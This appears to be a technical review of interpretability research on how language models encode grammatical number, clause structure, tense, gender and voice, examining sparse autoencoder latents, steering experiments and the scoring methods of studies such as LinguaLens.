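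Number reaches the verb by two main routes. In the direct one, attention copies it from "dogs" to the last token, where latents for plural verbs fire. The other passes through the token right after the subject, here "that". There, two latents in the attention step of layer 2 (counting from zero) have opposite effects on latent 429 in layer 4, which makes plural verbs more likely. Latent 1119, for singular subjects, inhibits 429, and latent 4007, for plural subjects, promotes it. A plural subject also raises 429 by suppressing 1119, which would otherwise inhibit it.

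At the output, the most important effect is also a suppression. One latent of the output vectors promotes singular verbs by default, and a plural subject reduces its activation. Other latents promote plural verbs directly, including one for plural verbs in other languages, but their effects are less important.

Latent 429 comes closest to representing "plural matrix subject", the plural subject of the main clause. After a plural subject, it stays active on every token of a long relative clause. This causes errors when the clause has a singular subject of its own. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but 429 still signals the plural "lawyers". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed 429 from the last token of such sentences, singular verbs became more likely.

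A successful intervention isn't enough to show that the model uses a latent for agreement. Turning up latent 961 in the feed-forward step of layer 4 at the end of a relative clause strongly promotes plural verbs. Without intervention, however, its value there depends on whether the noun inside the clause is singular or plural, not on the main subject, so the model does not use it for agreement with the main subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a latent should also distinguish the relevant sentences when no one intervenes.

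### Plural as the marked number

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find latents for both singular and plural nouns. In Pythia 70M, they found singular-noun latents only with their longest sentences. Everywhere else, the noun latents were high for plurals and low for singulars. They suggest that the model marks plural nouns and represents singular ones by the absence of that mark, which linguists call a privative representation.

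They checked this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only with dictionaries they trained on the embeddings. The table gives the main plural latent in each model. The first number in each cell is the strength of removing the latent from a plural noun, and the second is the strength of adding it to a singular noun.

| Model | Verb after a relative clause | Verb after a prepositional phrase | Verb inside a relative clause |
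|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

The replication supports one half of the asymmetry better than the other. Nearly all the effective latents in all three models represent the plural, and the only exception in the table's experiments is a weaker latent in Llama. Removing the plural works better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but the opposite is true for Llama's main latent. The researchers tested every latent in the two larger models' dictionaries because searching by slope had missed some.

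A model that marks only plurals can still have a single number direction, but the direction then represents plurality rather than a contrast between singular and plural. Suppose plural nouns have a projection of 1 on the direction, singular nouns −1, and words without number 0. Ablating the direction moves every noun to 0, so the model should no longer favour either verb form. If plurals instead have a projection of 1 and everything else 0, ablation turns plurals into singulars and leaves singulars unchanged. A probe trained on nouns would work equally well in both cases, and the difference in means would point the same way. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to look at words without number or at the errors that ablation causes.

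The autoencoder itself might produce the asymmetry, since sparsity makes it less likely to learn a latent for the more common value. Neurons provide a check that doesn't depend on a dictionary. Yao and colleagues built a small agreement circuit for Pythia 1B with ten neurons at the subject. These neurons fire strongly on plural nouns, but about the same on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns. The models also favoured singular verbs after every subject early in training, before they had learned agreement.

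If the passive is the marked value of voice in the same way, ablating a passive latent should make the model process passive sentences as active but have no effect on active sentences.

### One number direction or several

Plural is also split across several latents in the embeddings of Pythia 70M, where Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight that affect a verb after a relative clause. One fires most on groups of people, such as "citizens" and "employees", another on objects such as "lamps" and "balloons", and a third on words to do with art, religion and learning. A latent labelled "plural" could therefore cover only some plural nouns.

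The eight latents interact. The effects of removing each one individually sum to 3.6, where 1 is enough to make the sentence behave like a singular, while the effects of adding each one sum to only 0.79. One explanation is that later layers respond to the plural only when most of the signal is present, so losing one part has a larger effect than gaining one. The larger models each have only one dominant plural latent, with one or two weaker ones in some sentence types.

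Information about grammatical number becomes more concentrated on its way to the verb. In Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues found one attention head that carries most of it. Swapping the head's whole output between singular and plural sentences moved the prediction 68% of the way to the other number. Swapping a single direction in the 256-dimensional output moved it 71% of the way, and swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. Swapping the complete circuit, which includes this head and 18 neurons, moved it 83% of the way, and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

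This is strong evidence that one direction can control number, but only at one point in the model. Yao and colleagues also found a single number direction in the residual stream at each layer, but it appeared to change between layers as the feed-forward steps added more information.

Training also affects how concentrated the representation of number is. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia 1B already chose the right verbs for 99% of its test pairs. At that point, it took about 555 neurons at the subject to produce half of the effect on agreement, compared with about 31 by the end of training. A model can therefore handle a property well while its representation of that property is still spread across many neurons.

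### Sentences with two possible structures

Clause structure is harder to trace because no single word carries it. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied it with garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. They used two main types:

| Type | Beginning of sentence | If the last noun is an object | If it is a subject |
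|---|---|---|---|
| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | full stop | "was", as in "was too long" |
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | comma | "was" |

NP/S and NP/Z sentences are named for what can follow the first verb: a noun phrase (NP) or a whole sentence (S) in the first type, and a noun phrase or nothing (Z, for zero) in the second. NP/Z sentences start with a subordinate clause, like "When he left, she slept", but have no comma after it, so the model has to infer where the clause ends.

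Hanna and Mueller ran 24 garden-path sentences of each type through Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Both models favoured the object reading for NP/Z and the subject reading for NP/S. They then used averaged gradients to find latents that affect the choice between the two continuations. They used the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues for Pythia and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma.

They labelled the latents by hand because automatic labels tended to describe words or topics rather than syntax. Marks and colleagues had noticed the same problem with human judges, who often described a latent's topic and missed a pattern such as "plural nouns". A search for grammatical labels can therefore miss latents that respond to grammar.

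### Word detectors and clause latents

In Pythia 70M, the circuits contained 65 latents for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. Most were word detectors in the embeddings and the first two layers. Latent 8234 at layer 0, for example, fires only on "the". Although that word fits either reading, the latent affects which one the model favours. Other early latents fire on all nouns or on past-tense verbs.

Latents for clause structure appear mainly in the upper half of the model:

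| Layer and latent | Where it fires | What it means for the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3, latent 835 | Subjects of clauses that follow a verb like "knew" | "The song" begins a new clause |
| 4, latent 8505 | Objects and nouns in prepositional phrases | "The song" or "the bill" is an object |
| 4, latent 14907 | Words that could end a subordinate clause | The clause ends at "signed" or at "bill", depending on where it fires |

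The last of these is the most relevant to clause order, since it marks a boundary where there is no comma. It does not show which clause comes first, because a subordinate clause has an end whether it comes first or last. Gemma 2 2B has a similar division, with word-level latents in the lower layers and more syntactic ones in the higher layers. Its circuits have 182 latents for NP/Z and 179 for NP/S.

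The circuits are far from complete. Faithfulness was 0.20 for NP/S and 3.48 for NP/Z in Pythia, and 0.07 and 0.23 in Gemma. A score of 3.48 means the circuit's preference was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, probably because the circuit omits many latents that favour the object reading. Faithfulness gets close to 1 only with many hundreds of latents in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, which is too many to label by hand.

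### Switching the reading

To test whether the models use these latents, Hanna and Mueller changed them while the model ran. For "After the politician signed the bill", they turned the clause-end latents up at "signed". At "bill", they turned the subject latents up and the object and clause-end latents off. Pythia had assigned a higher probability to a comma, but these changes made "was" more likely. For NP/S sentences they made the opposite change, and the full stop became more likely than "was". Changing the same number of random latents had no such effect.

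The result also held on nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, so the latents were not specific to the 24 sentences used to find them. But the edits changed several groups of latents together, and for NP/Z sentences they did so at more than one token. They therefore show that a set of latents can control the reading, but not that a single latent or direction could do so alone.

In Gemma 2 2B, the NP/Z edit again made "was" more likely than a comma. The NP/S result is weaker. The edit raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and left "was" at 0.000000001, so the two together still had less than half a percent of the probability. The edit may have disrupted the sentence more than it switched the reading. Researchers studying voice should also check that the edited model still writes a normal sentence, not just that one option is more likely than another.

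### A word's number and a clause's structure

Grammatical number comes from one word, and a single latent in the embeddings can already move the model's verb prediction more than halfway from plural to singular. A clause's structure depends on how several words relate, so the model has to build it from context. Latents for different structures can also be active at once. On the ambiguous sentences, Hanna and Mueller found that more than half of Pythia's latents for each reading were active, with average values between 0.27 and 0.41. The value of one subject latent therefore doesn't show which reading the model favours, because object latents may be active at the same time.

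They found the same mixture with a nonlinear probe that predicts whether the noun depends on the verb. The probe favoured one reading for each sentence type but gave the other a moderate probability. In layers 3 and 4, the latents that most affected the probe included 35–45% of those in the circuits, although the probe predicts the sentence's structure and the circuits track the effect of that structure on the next word.

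Agreement also requires the model to find which noun is the subject, which depends on more than a single word. This part of agreement is the closest to voice, and the latents explain it least well. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained separate dictionaries on the vectors that an attention head uses to decide which tokens to read from. They removed latents one at a time from a head that carries number from the subject to the verb. About 11.0% of the latents more than halved the connection when removed, but so did 11.6% of random directions. They could follow number once the head had found the subject, but they found no latent for "subject of this verb".

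Latents that control the next word may not affect how the model uses the sentence later. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma 2 2B complete garden-path sentences and asked about their meaning. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" should be no, because someone fed the boy. Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly. But the latents behind its answers barely overlapped with those that had affected the next word, and changing the subject and object latents made little difference to the answers. A direction that makes Gemma write "by the dog" after "The cat was chased" might also have no effect on its answer to "Who chased the cat?"

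## Tense, gender and number across languages

A latent that fires on English past-tense verbs might detect only the ending "-ed". One that also fires on German "ging" ("went") and Turkish "aradı" ("called") must respond to more than "-ed", which neither word has. Testing other languages can therefore help show whether a latent represents a grammatical category or only its English markers. This evidence isn't conclusive alone, since a latent could also respond to a list of endings from several languages.

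Before researchers had sparse autoencoder dictionaries, they had found that language models use some of the same neurons for grammar in different languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) measured this overlap for categories such as gender and tense, and found more of it between closely related languages.

### Shared latents in Llama and Aya

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for latents shared across languages in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. Over 90% of Llama 3's training text is English, while Aya 23 is designed for 23 languages. For each model, the researchers trained a dictionary of about 33,000 latents on the middle layer's residual stream, using mostly English text.

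To check whether Llama's dictionary also worked on other languages, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well as with its original activations, and 0 means it does as badly as with the activations set to zero. The dictionary scored 0.93 on English and French, 0.85 on Turkish and 0.81 on Chinese. A property could therefore look less shared in Chinese partly because the dictionary captures the model's activations less well in that language.

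The team then took sentences in 23 languages from treebanks, which are collections of text with grammatical labels. For each language and property they trained a linear probe on the sum of a sentence's activations. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each latent moved each probe, and listed the 32 with the largest effects. The overlap between languages is

overlap = latents on both lists / latents on either list

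The overlap reached about 50% for some properties. Two lists of 32 with that much overlap have about 21 latents in common, since 21/(32 + 32 − 21) = 0.49. Latent 22860 was on the list for all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was higher for properties that more languages mark, such as number, and was mostly similar in the two models. Llama shared grammar between languages despite its English-heavy training.

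Lists for different properties overlapped much less, by 13.9% on average. The lists for masculine gender and singular number were an exception at 40.6%, probably because many words mark both. French "il" ("he"), for example, is masculine and singular, and changing either one gives a different word.

Brinkmann and colleagues next ablated latents, setting them to zero, and tested the probes again. When they ablated every latent on at least two languages' lists, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which is near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it nearly as far, to 64%.

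Some drop in probe accuracy was expected, because the researchers chose these latents for their effect on the probes. The more informative result is that so few of them account for most of the drop. The study's website, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), describes the drop as a loss of the model's ability to predict grammatical properties. But the ablation experiment measured the accuracy of the probes, not the model's predictions.

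### Clamping one latent during translation

A translation experiment tested the model's output directly. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they clamped one latent, meaning that they held it at a fixed value. This changes the activation x to

x′ = x + (v − f)d

where f is the latent's own value, v the fixed value and d the decoder direction. The reconstruction error stays in place. If a latent is at 0, its highest recorded value is 10 and the researchers clamp it at twice that, they add 20 units along d.

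They chose one shared latent by hand for each property, tried several multiples of its highest value, and kept the one that worked best. They changed only the last token at each generation step. To score the result, they gave the finished translation back to the unmodified model and checked whether the probe's label had changed, for example from present to past. Each setting had 64 sentences.

Editing one latent was often enough to change the label, but some properties often needed more than one. The edits were also fairly selective, since the probe labels for other properties rarely changed. This test covers only properties with a probe, and voice had none, so it would not detect a change from active to passive.

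On more natural sentences, the edit sometimes failed or made the model write nonsense. The clamped values had to be tuned for each property and language, and usually had to be higher than any the latent reached on ordinary text. Extreme values can make the model repeat the same token forever. The experiment therefore shows that one direction can change tense, gender or number in several languages, but not that the model normally relies on that direction alone.

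Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe did not similarly affect what the model wrote. They suspect that representing a property and producing it are partly separate in the model.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap when they studied how Gemma starts a translation. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 latents were active at the relevant tokens in all four language combinations they searched. The researchers doubled each latent and then set it to zero. Only latent 5717 at layer 10 clearly improved translations when doubled and harmed them when removed, and it did so in all 23 language settings they then tested. In Gemma 3 4B, again only one of 22 latents passed. These latents concern translation, not grammar, but a latent that fires on passives in ten languages could also fail such a test.

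### What languages share and what they keep apart

Boguraev and colleagues found similar results without a dictionary, using directions they trained in multilingual models. Besides filler-gap sentences, they tested number ("The men near the cabinet" → "are") and gender ("Mary lied because" → "she"). A direction trained in one language also changed predictions in others, where it worked better than on the controls. As with filler-gap sentences, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax.

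A shared direction may miss distinctions that only one of the languages makes. English has only singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for exactly two things. Boguraev and colleagues point out that their method could show weaker transfer between such languages but would not reveal the dual itself.

Other latents are specific to a single language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports 540 of them among two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. Latents shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. A search of only the late layers may therefore find fewer shared latents.

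Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested what such language-specific latents respond to. The same Hindi words activated almost entirely different sets of latents in Hindi's own script and in Latin letters. Shuffling the words of each sentence usually changed the sets much less. These latents seem to respond more to spelling and vocabulary than to sentence structure.

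This doesn't contradict the results for tense and number, because Verma and colleagues deliberately selected latents tied to one language. It does suggest adding a check that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend for claims about meaning or grammar that should not depend on script. A latent for the past tense, for example, should still fire when the same sentence is written in another alphabet.

### Where Llama carries tense

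*TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) traced tense through Llama 3.1 8B in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. Thai is a useful addition because its verbs do not change with tense, so speakers use separate words such as "already" or "tomorrow".

Linear probes could detect tense from the early layers onward. Probes trained on one language worked best on others from the same family, and transfer from most languages to Hindi and Thai was poor.

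To find where the model uses tense, the researchers gave it a sentence followed by an unfinished copy. In one example, the sentence is about a cat that relaxed on a mat and then "ate an apple", and the copy stops just before "ate". They added random noise to the embeddings of the verbs, which made the expected "ate" less likely. Then they restored the original activations at one part of the model at a time and measured

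recovery = p("ate") after restoring − p("ate") with noise

Recovery peaked in the attention outputs around layer 16 in all eight languages. This locates the information by layer but doesn't show that the languages share a direction there. The prompt also contains the expected verb, so part of the recovery may come from copying "ate" rather than from the past tense.

### Turning up tense latents

The team then looked for English tense latents at layers 15 and 16. They first tried *Llama Scope*, the public set of dictionaries for this model, but replacing the activations with its reconstructions cut accuracy on past-tense questions from 81% to 13% before any steering. They therefore trained their own dictionaries on Wikipedia text in seven languages, which kept accuracy at 81%.

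The questions came from a cloze test, in which the model fills a gap:

- Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman.
- A) barks, B) barked, C) will bark.

The model answers with a letter, and guessing would score about 33%. The researchers chose sets of latents that improved accuracy on 30 practice questions per tense, then multiplied those latents' values during the test of 500 questions. The table shows the best setting for each tense, with the latents at five times their normal values.

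| Latents turned up | Past questions correct | Present questions correct | Future questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 39% | 76% |
| Past, layer 15 | 84% | 36% | 85% |
| Present, layers 15 and 16 | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| Future, layer 15 | 83% | 38% | 87% |

The largest gain is 11 points, but the latents are not specific to one tense. Turning up the "past" latents helped with future questions more than with past ones. The 24 latents in the future set include all six in the past set and all 11 in the present set. Some of these latents may make the model better at the test in general.

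The test is also a weak measure of how well steering controls what the model writes. The word "yesterday" already indicates the right answer, so the steering doesn't have to override anything, and the model never has to write a verb. Setting the latents to zero lowered accuracy by only a few points, perhaps because the model can get the same information in other ways.

The English latents also helped in German, although the dictionaries' training text included no German. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on past-tense questions and from 60% to 72% on present-tense questions, but did not improve on future-tense questions. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect word order is responsible. German puts the main verb at the end in "Sie wird einen Apfel essen" ("She will eat an apple"), so tense information may be at different tokens and layers than in English.

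### Steering tense and aspect in whole sentences

Aspect describes how an event unfolds in time. "She is driving" presents the event as ongoing, and "She has driven" presents it as complete. Aspect is closer to voice than tense is, because English forms both aspect and the passive with an auxiliary and a changed form of the verb. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered English tense and aspect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

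They found their directions with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within a class. For each class, such as "past", the direction is

u = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖

Here m is the average activation for the class minus the overall average. C is the covariance matrix of activations within the class, and C⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, so multiplying by C⁺ is like dividing by C. Suppose m is (2, 2), and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. Dividing gives (0.5, 2), which has the direction (0.24, 0.97). The average alone would weight both coordinates equally, but this direction puts most of the weight on the second, which varies less.

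The directions for tense and aspect were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, so the model can represent the two separately. The near-right angle could be due to chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016.

The researchers added a direction at each step of writing and counted the outputs that had the intended property and were not broken:

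| Task | Property | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write any sentence | Tense | 94% | 96% |
| Write any sentence | Aspect | 66% | 51% |

Success rates were lower, from 18% to 73%, when the model had to repeat a given sentence or change its tense or aspect. These tasks often require a different form from the one the steering promotes.

The side effects depended on how strongly, where and for how long the researchers steered. Llama needed strengths of 5 to 25 and Qwen 100 to 250, probably because Qwen's activation vectors are longer. In one repetition example, steering Llama towards the past just before the verb turned "It is snowing" into "It was snowing". Steering at the first token of the verb changed nothing, and continuing to steer during generation produced "It was a day". The researchers compared these positions on only a handful of sentences.

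Steering could also change the topic. When the researchers steered Llama towards the present, its sentence about the sun shining became one about a 25-year-old student. Steering towards the future changed "The new policy will require all employees to undergo a background check" into "The new policy will be implemented in all schools". Both sentences are in the future tense, but the voice changed from active to passive. Klerings and colleagues used probes to check only tense and aspect, so their scores could not reflect the change of voice.

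### Voice and clause order in other languages

None of these studies tests whether a latent or direction separates active from passive sentences across languages, or marks which clause comes first. Brinkmann and colleagues compare case, gender, number, person, tense and polarity (whether a form is negative), which languages usually mark on individual words.

The nearest evidence on voice is behavioural. In structural priming, one sentence makes the next more likely to have the same structure: people who have just used an active sentence are more likely to use another active than a passive. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) tested models for priming between sentences in different languages and found it in most comparisons. This suggests that the models share some grammatical structure between languages, but it doesn't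 identify a direction or a latent.

The treebank method could extend to voice, because languages mark the passive differently. Turkish adds a suffix to the verb, while German uses "werden" with a participle, so a latent that fires on both can't be a detector for the English word "was". Clause order would need another design, because it has no ending or auxiliary to compare across languages, and summing activations across tokens mostly loses the order.

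## LinguaLens: searching a dictionary for 145 linguistic phenomena

Brinkmann and colleagues left voice out of their comparison of languages, but *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes it. The study looked for latents for 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from prefixes and the passive to hyperbole and politeness. It used Llama 3.1 8B with OpenSAE, a public set of dictionaries that covers all 32 of the model's layers and keeps the top 128 latents on each token.

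An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025), covers 18 phenomena with about 160 sentences each. Its results for individual latents help in judging the larger search.

### Sentences and their edited counterparts

For each phenomenon, the larger dataset pairs each of 50 sentences that show it with a minimally edited version that doesn't. In the passive example, the edit changes "is eaten" to "eats".

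The guidelines call for edits that preserve meaning, but changing only the verb from passive to active doesn't do that. "The fish is eaten" becomes "The fish eats", which makes the fish the eater. Keeping the event the same requires naming the eater and moving the fish, as in "The cat eats the fish". The first edit changes who eats and the second changes which noun comes first, so a latent could separate either pair of sentences without representing voice. If the subject is an apple, the first edit produces "The apple eats", and a latent that responds to implausible sentences would also separate that pair.

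The earlier version partly addressed this problem with two kinds of counterpart. For "The roof of the house was damaged", one counterpart deletes "of", which leaves an ungrammatical sentence. The other is a normal sentence that has "of" but no possession, such as "She is afraid of spiders". Latent 259762 at layer 20 separated the possessive sentences perfectly from both kinds, so it doesn't fire on every "of". It might still fire on any "of" that follows a noun. The equivalent control for voice would compare "She was chased" with "She was tired".

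No phenomenon on the list matches the contrast between "When he left, she slept" and "She slept when he left". The closest is extraposition, which turns "That he left is clear" into "It is clear that he left". This moves a clause to the end but also adds the word "it". Clefts and inversion change the order of phrases or words, and usually also add or move a marker.

### From activations to a score

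Some latents fire on nearly every sentence, so a search can't just pick the ones that fire most often on passives. In the earlier version, Jing and colleagues found 42 such latents at layer 26. When they ranked that layer's latents by the share of simile sentences each one fired on, the latent they were looking for came 29th. Removing the 42 raised it only to 13th.

The larger search therefore starts from a difference between the two sets of sentences:

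difference = average activation with the phenomenon − average activation without it

It then measures how reliably a latent separates them. Let p be the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which the latent fires, and q the share of counterparts on which it fires. Then

sufficiency = (p − q) / (1 − q)

necessity = (p − q) / p

Sufficiency estimates how often adding the phenomenon would switch on a latent that was silent. Necessity estimates how often removing the phenomenon would switch off a latent that was firing. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

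score = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

Suppose a latent fires on 45 of 50 passives and 20 of 50 active counterparts, so p is 0.9 and q is 0.4. Its sufficiency is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, its necessity is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and its score is 0.67. In the last step, a language model selects from the best candidates. This selection could have the same weakness as automatic labels, which Hanna and Mueller found tended to describe words or topics rather than syntax.

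The score is simpler than it looks. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives

score = 2(p − q) / (1 + p − q)

so it depends only on the gap between the two firing rates. A latent that fires on 40 of 50 passives and no actives scores 0.89. So does one that fires on all 50 passives and 10 actives. The first may cover only some kinds of passive, while the second may respond to something that passives share with other sentences. To tell them apart, we need the sufficiency and necessity values themselves.

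For syntax, the scores were 0.82 in English and 0.86 in Chinese. A single latent with a score of 0.82 has a gap of about 70 percentage points, for example firing on 42 of the 50 sentences with the phenomenon and 7 of the 50 without it.

### What a high score leaves open

If all the passive pairs were like "is eaten" and "eats", latents for the word "is" or for participles would also get perfect scores, because the edit that removes the passive also removes "is" and the participle.

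The size of the search makes this more likely to matter. The latents in the study are numbered up to nearly 260,000, so the 32 dictionaries together hold more than eight million. If the two sets of sentences differ consistently in any other way, such as length, a search through that many latents will probably find one that responds to the difference. Chance alone is not the problem, because a latent that fired at random on half of all sentences would have a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of sorting 100 of them perfectly.

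Ignoring weak activations can also raise a score. In the earlier version, Jing and colleagues ignored activations below a fifth of the latent's maximum when they calculated necessity. One simile latent activated at 3.29 on "like" in "Her eyes sparkled like stars" and at 0.56 in "He looks like his father". The sixfold difference is good evidence that the latent does more than detect the word, but the cutoff counts the weaker activation as zero, which hides the latent's partial response to the word.

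The dataset already contains sentences for a stricter test of the passive. Its separate entries for the present perfect ("She has eaten") and for "be" as a linking verb ("She is tall") would show whether a latent responds just to participles or to "be". Its middle verbs ("The book sells well"), whose subject is acted on although the verb looks active, would show whether a latent responds to the passive form or to any subject that is acted on.

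Even a latent that passed all of these tests might not affect what the model writes. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia 70M, more latents fire on plural nouns than affect the verb.

### Passive voice in the first three layers

Jing and colleagues sorted the phenomena into stages by layer. Passive voice and extraposition appear in layers 0 to 2, and relative clauses, clefts and inversion in layers 3 to 8. If this is right, much of the model's processing of voice happens in the first tenth of its layers.

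The ranking behind these stages uses only 50 sentences for each phenomenon, so a small change in activation can look like the end of a processing stage. The earlier version, for example, measured a latent's importance at each layer by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the latent that fires on the largest share of sentences, 1/2 for the next, and so on. Suppose a passive latent fires on all 50 sentences at one layer and ranks first. If it fires on only 49 at the next layer and one other latent fires on all 50, its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. If four others fire on all 50, it falls to 0.2.

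Jing and colleagues found sharp peaks in reciprocal rank, but the activation values changed much more smoothly. They typically rose, levelled off and then fell, and most of the latents were active across a wide range of layers. A stage is therefore better understood as the layers where a phenomenon stands out from the rest of the dictionary, since other layers can represent it too.

To follow a latent through the model, LinguaLens also applied one layer's dictionary to the activations of other layers and tracked the latent with the same index. Sparse autoencoders work best on the layer they were trained on, so a latent could fade at a distant layer either because the model no longer represents the property or because it represents the property along a different direction. The second explanation is plausible because Yao and Boguraev found that the direction for grammatical number in Pythia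 1B appeared to change between layers.

Some of the study's other results don't fully match the stages. Linking verbs are in the group for layers 0 to 2, yet the linking-verb latent used for interventions is at layer 18. In the earlier version, the best example of an inversion latent, number 17802 at layer 21, separated inverted sentences perfectly from their counterparts. These results don't contradict each other, because a model can have several latents for one phenomenon at different depths, but the layer assigned to a phenomenon depends on which latent represents it. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) reused sentence pairs for 90 of the phenomena on Gemma 2 and found that syntactic alternations peak in later layers.

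We would also expect the passive to appear in early layers if its latents detect its markers, like the word detectors in the first layers of Pythia. "Is" and "eaten" are usually adjacent, so one attention step is enough to combine them, whether or not the resulting latent represents the passive as a category.

### Turning single latents up and off

To test whether the latents affect what the model writes, Jing and colleagues set one latent at a time to 10 (enhancement) or 0 (ablation) while Llama answered a prompt. GPT-4o then compared up to 100 tokens of the resulting text with text from the unedited model and judged which showed the phenomenon more prominently. Enhancement succeeded if the edit made the phenomenon more prominent, and ablation if it made it less prominent. As a control, they made the same changes to random latents in the same layer.

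A value of 10 is high for these dictionaries. In the examples above, the simile latent reached 3.29 on a clear simile, and a latent for intransitive verbs reached 1.37 on "traveled".

| Phenomenon and layer | Enhancement succeeded (control) | Ablation succeeded (control) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, 8 | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) | 8.3 |
| Linking verb, 18 | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) | 22.9 |
| Cause and effect, 22 | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) | 12.0 |
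| Simile, 26 | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) | 6.9 |
| Politeness, 31 | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) | 46.9 |

The scores combine the two kinds of intervention in the same way as before:

enhancement effect = (success − control) / (1 − control)

ablation effect = (success − control) / success

score = 100 × harmonic mean of the two effects

For linking verbs, the enhancement effect is (0.52 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.368, and the ablation effect is (0.48 − 0.40)/0.48 = 0.167. The harmonic mean is

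2 × 0.368 × 0.167 / (0.368 + 0.167) ≈ 0.229

which gives the 22.9 in the table.

With 50 trials per condition, the ablation rates of 48% and 40% are 24 and 20 successes. The standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance. If ablation had only matched its control, the score would have been 0, even though enhancement succeeded 26 times against 12 for its control. The score therefore makes the enhancement evidence look much weaker than it is, and the ablation evidence much stronger.

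There may also have been fewer than 50 separate trials. With 50 trials, success rates can be any multiple of 2%, but all 20 rates in the table are multiples of 4%. If odd and even counts were equally likely, this would happen by chance in about one table in a million. With 25 trials, every rate would be a multiple of 4%, and the ablation result would be 12 successes against 10. The paper also gives the number of random control latents as 25 in one place and 50 in another.

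The simile score has another problem. Ablating the simile latent reduced the prominence of similes slightly less often than ablating random latents did, so its ablation effect is negative. The scoring rule replaces a negative effect with half its absolute value, because Jing and colleagues did not want one failed test to erase the evidence from the other. But this makes the score rise as the effect gets more negative, so a latent with a negative effect could outscore one with no effect.

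### No test of voice, and effects that people can't easily see

The search found latents that separate passives from their edited counterparts, but the published intervention table has no test of voice or clause order. It therefore gives no evidence that increasing a latent's activation would make Llama write a passive, or that changing any latent could make Llama move a clause to the front.

The linking-verb latent is the closest to voice because English uses "be" both as a linking verb ("The room is bright") and to form the passive ("The room is cleaned"). When Jing and colleagues turned this latent up and asked Llama about its ideal room, both sentences of the reply used "be". They asked GPT-4o only about linking verbs, so an increase in passives would not have counted. A test of voice would need to check both, because a latent that promotes "be" in general would produce more passives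 without representing the passive.

The other important limit is that the effects were small. Jing and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge because people could not easily see what changing one latent in one layer had done. Its instructions defined "prominence" broadly, covering how often the phenomenon occurred, how accurate it was and what it added to the text, so a change in any of these could affect the verdict.

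Jing and colleagues' examples show how hard the outputs are to judge. When Llama was asked for a sentence about winter with the simile latent turned up, it described breath as "an icy haze". Jing and colleagues treat this as a simile, but it is closer to a metaphor. Turning up the past-tense latent produced broken text with many past-tense verbs.

That past-tense result, 12% against 4%, is also far below the 94% that Klerings and colleagues reached when they steered tense in the same model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Klerings and colleagues counted sentences with the intended tense, while GPT-4o compared how prominent the past tense was in two texts. The low figure may be due to the choice of latent, layer or strength, so it is weak evidence about whether one direction can steer tense.

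Success rates in the controls were rarely near 50%. Turning up random latents seldom made a phenomenon more prominent, but switching them off often seemed to make it less prominent. Jing and colleagues suspect that the changes lowered the quality of the text, which affected the judge. Ablating the past-tense latent had a 48% success rate, but this is weak evidence of an effect because ablating random latents reached 44%.

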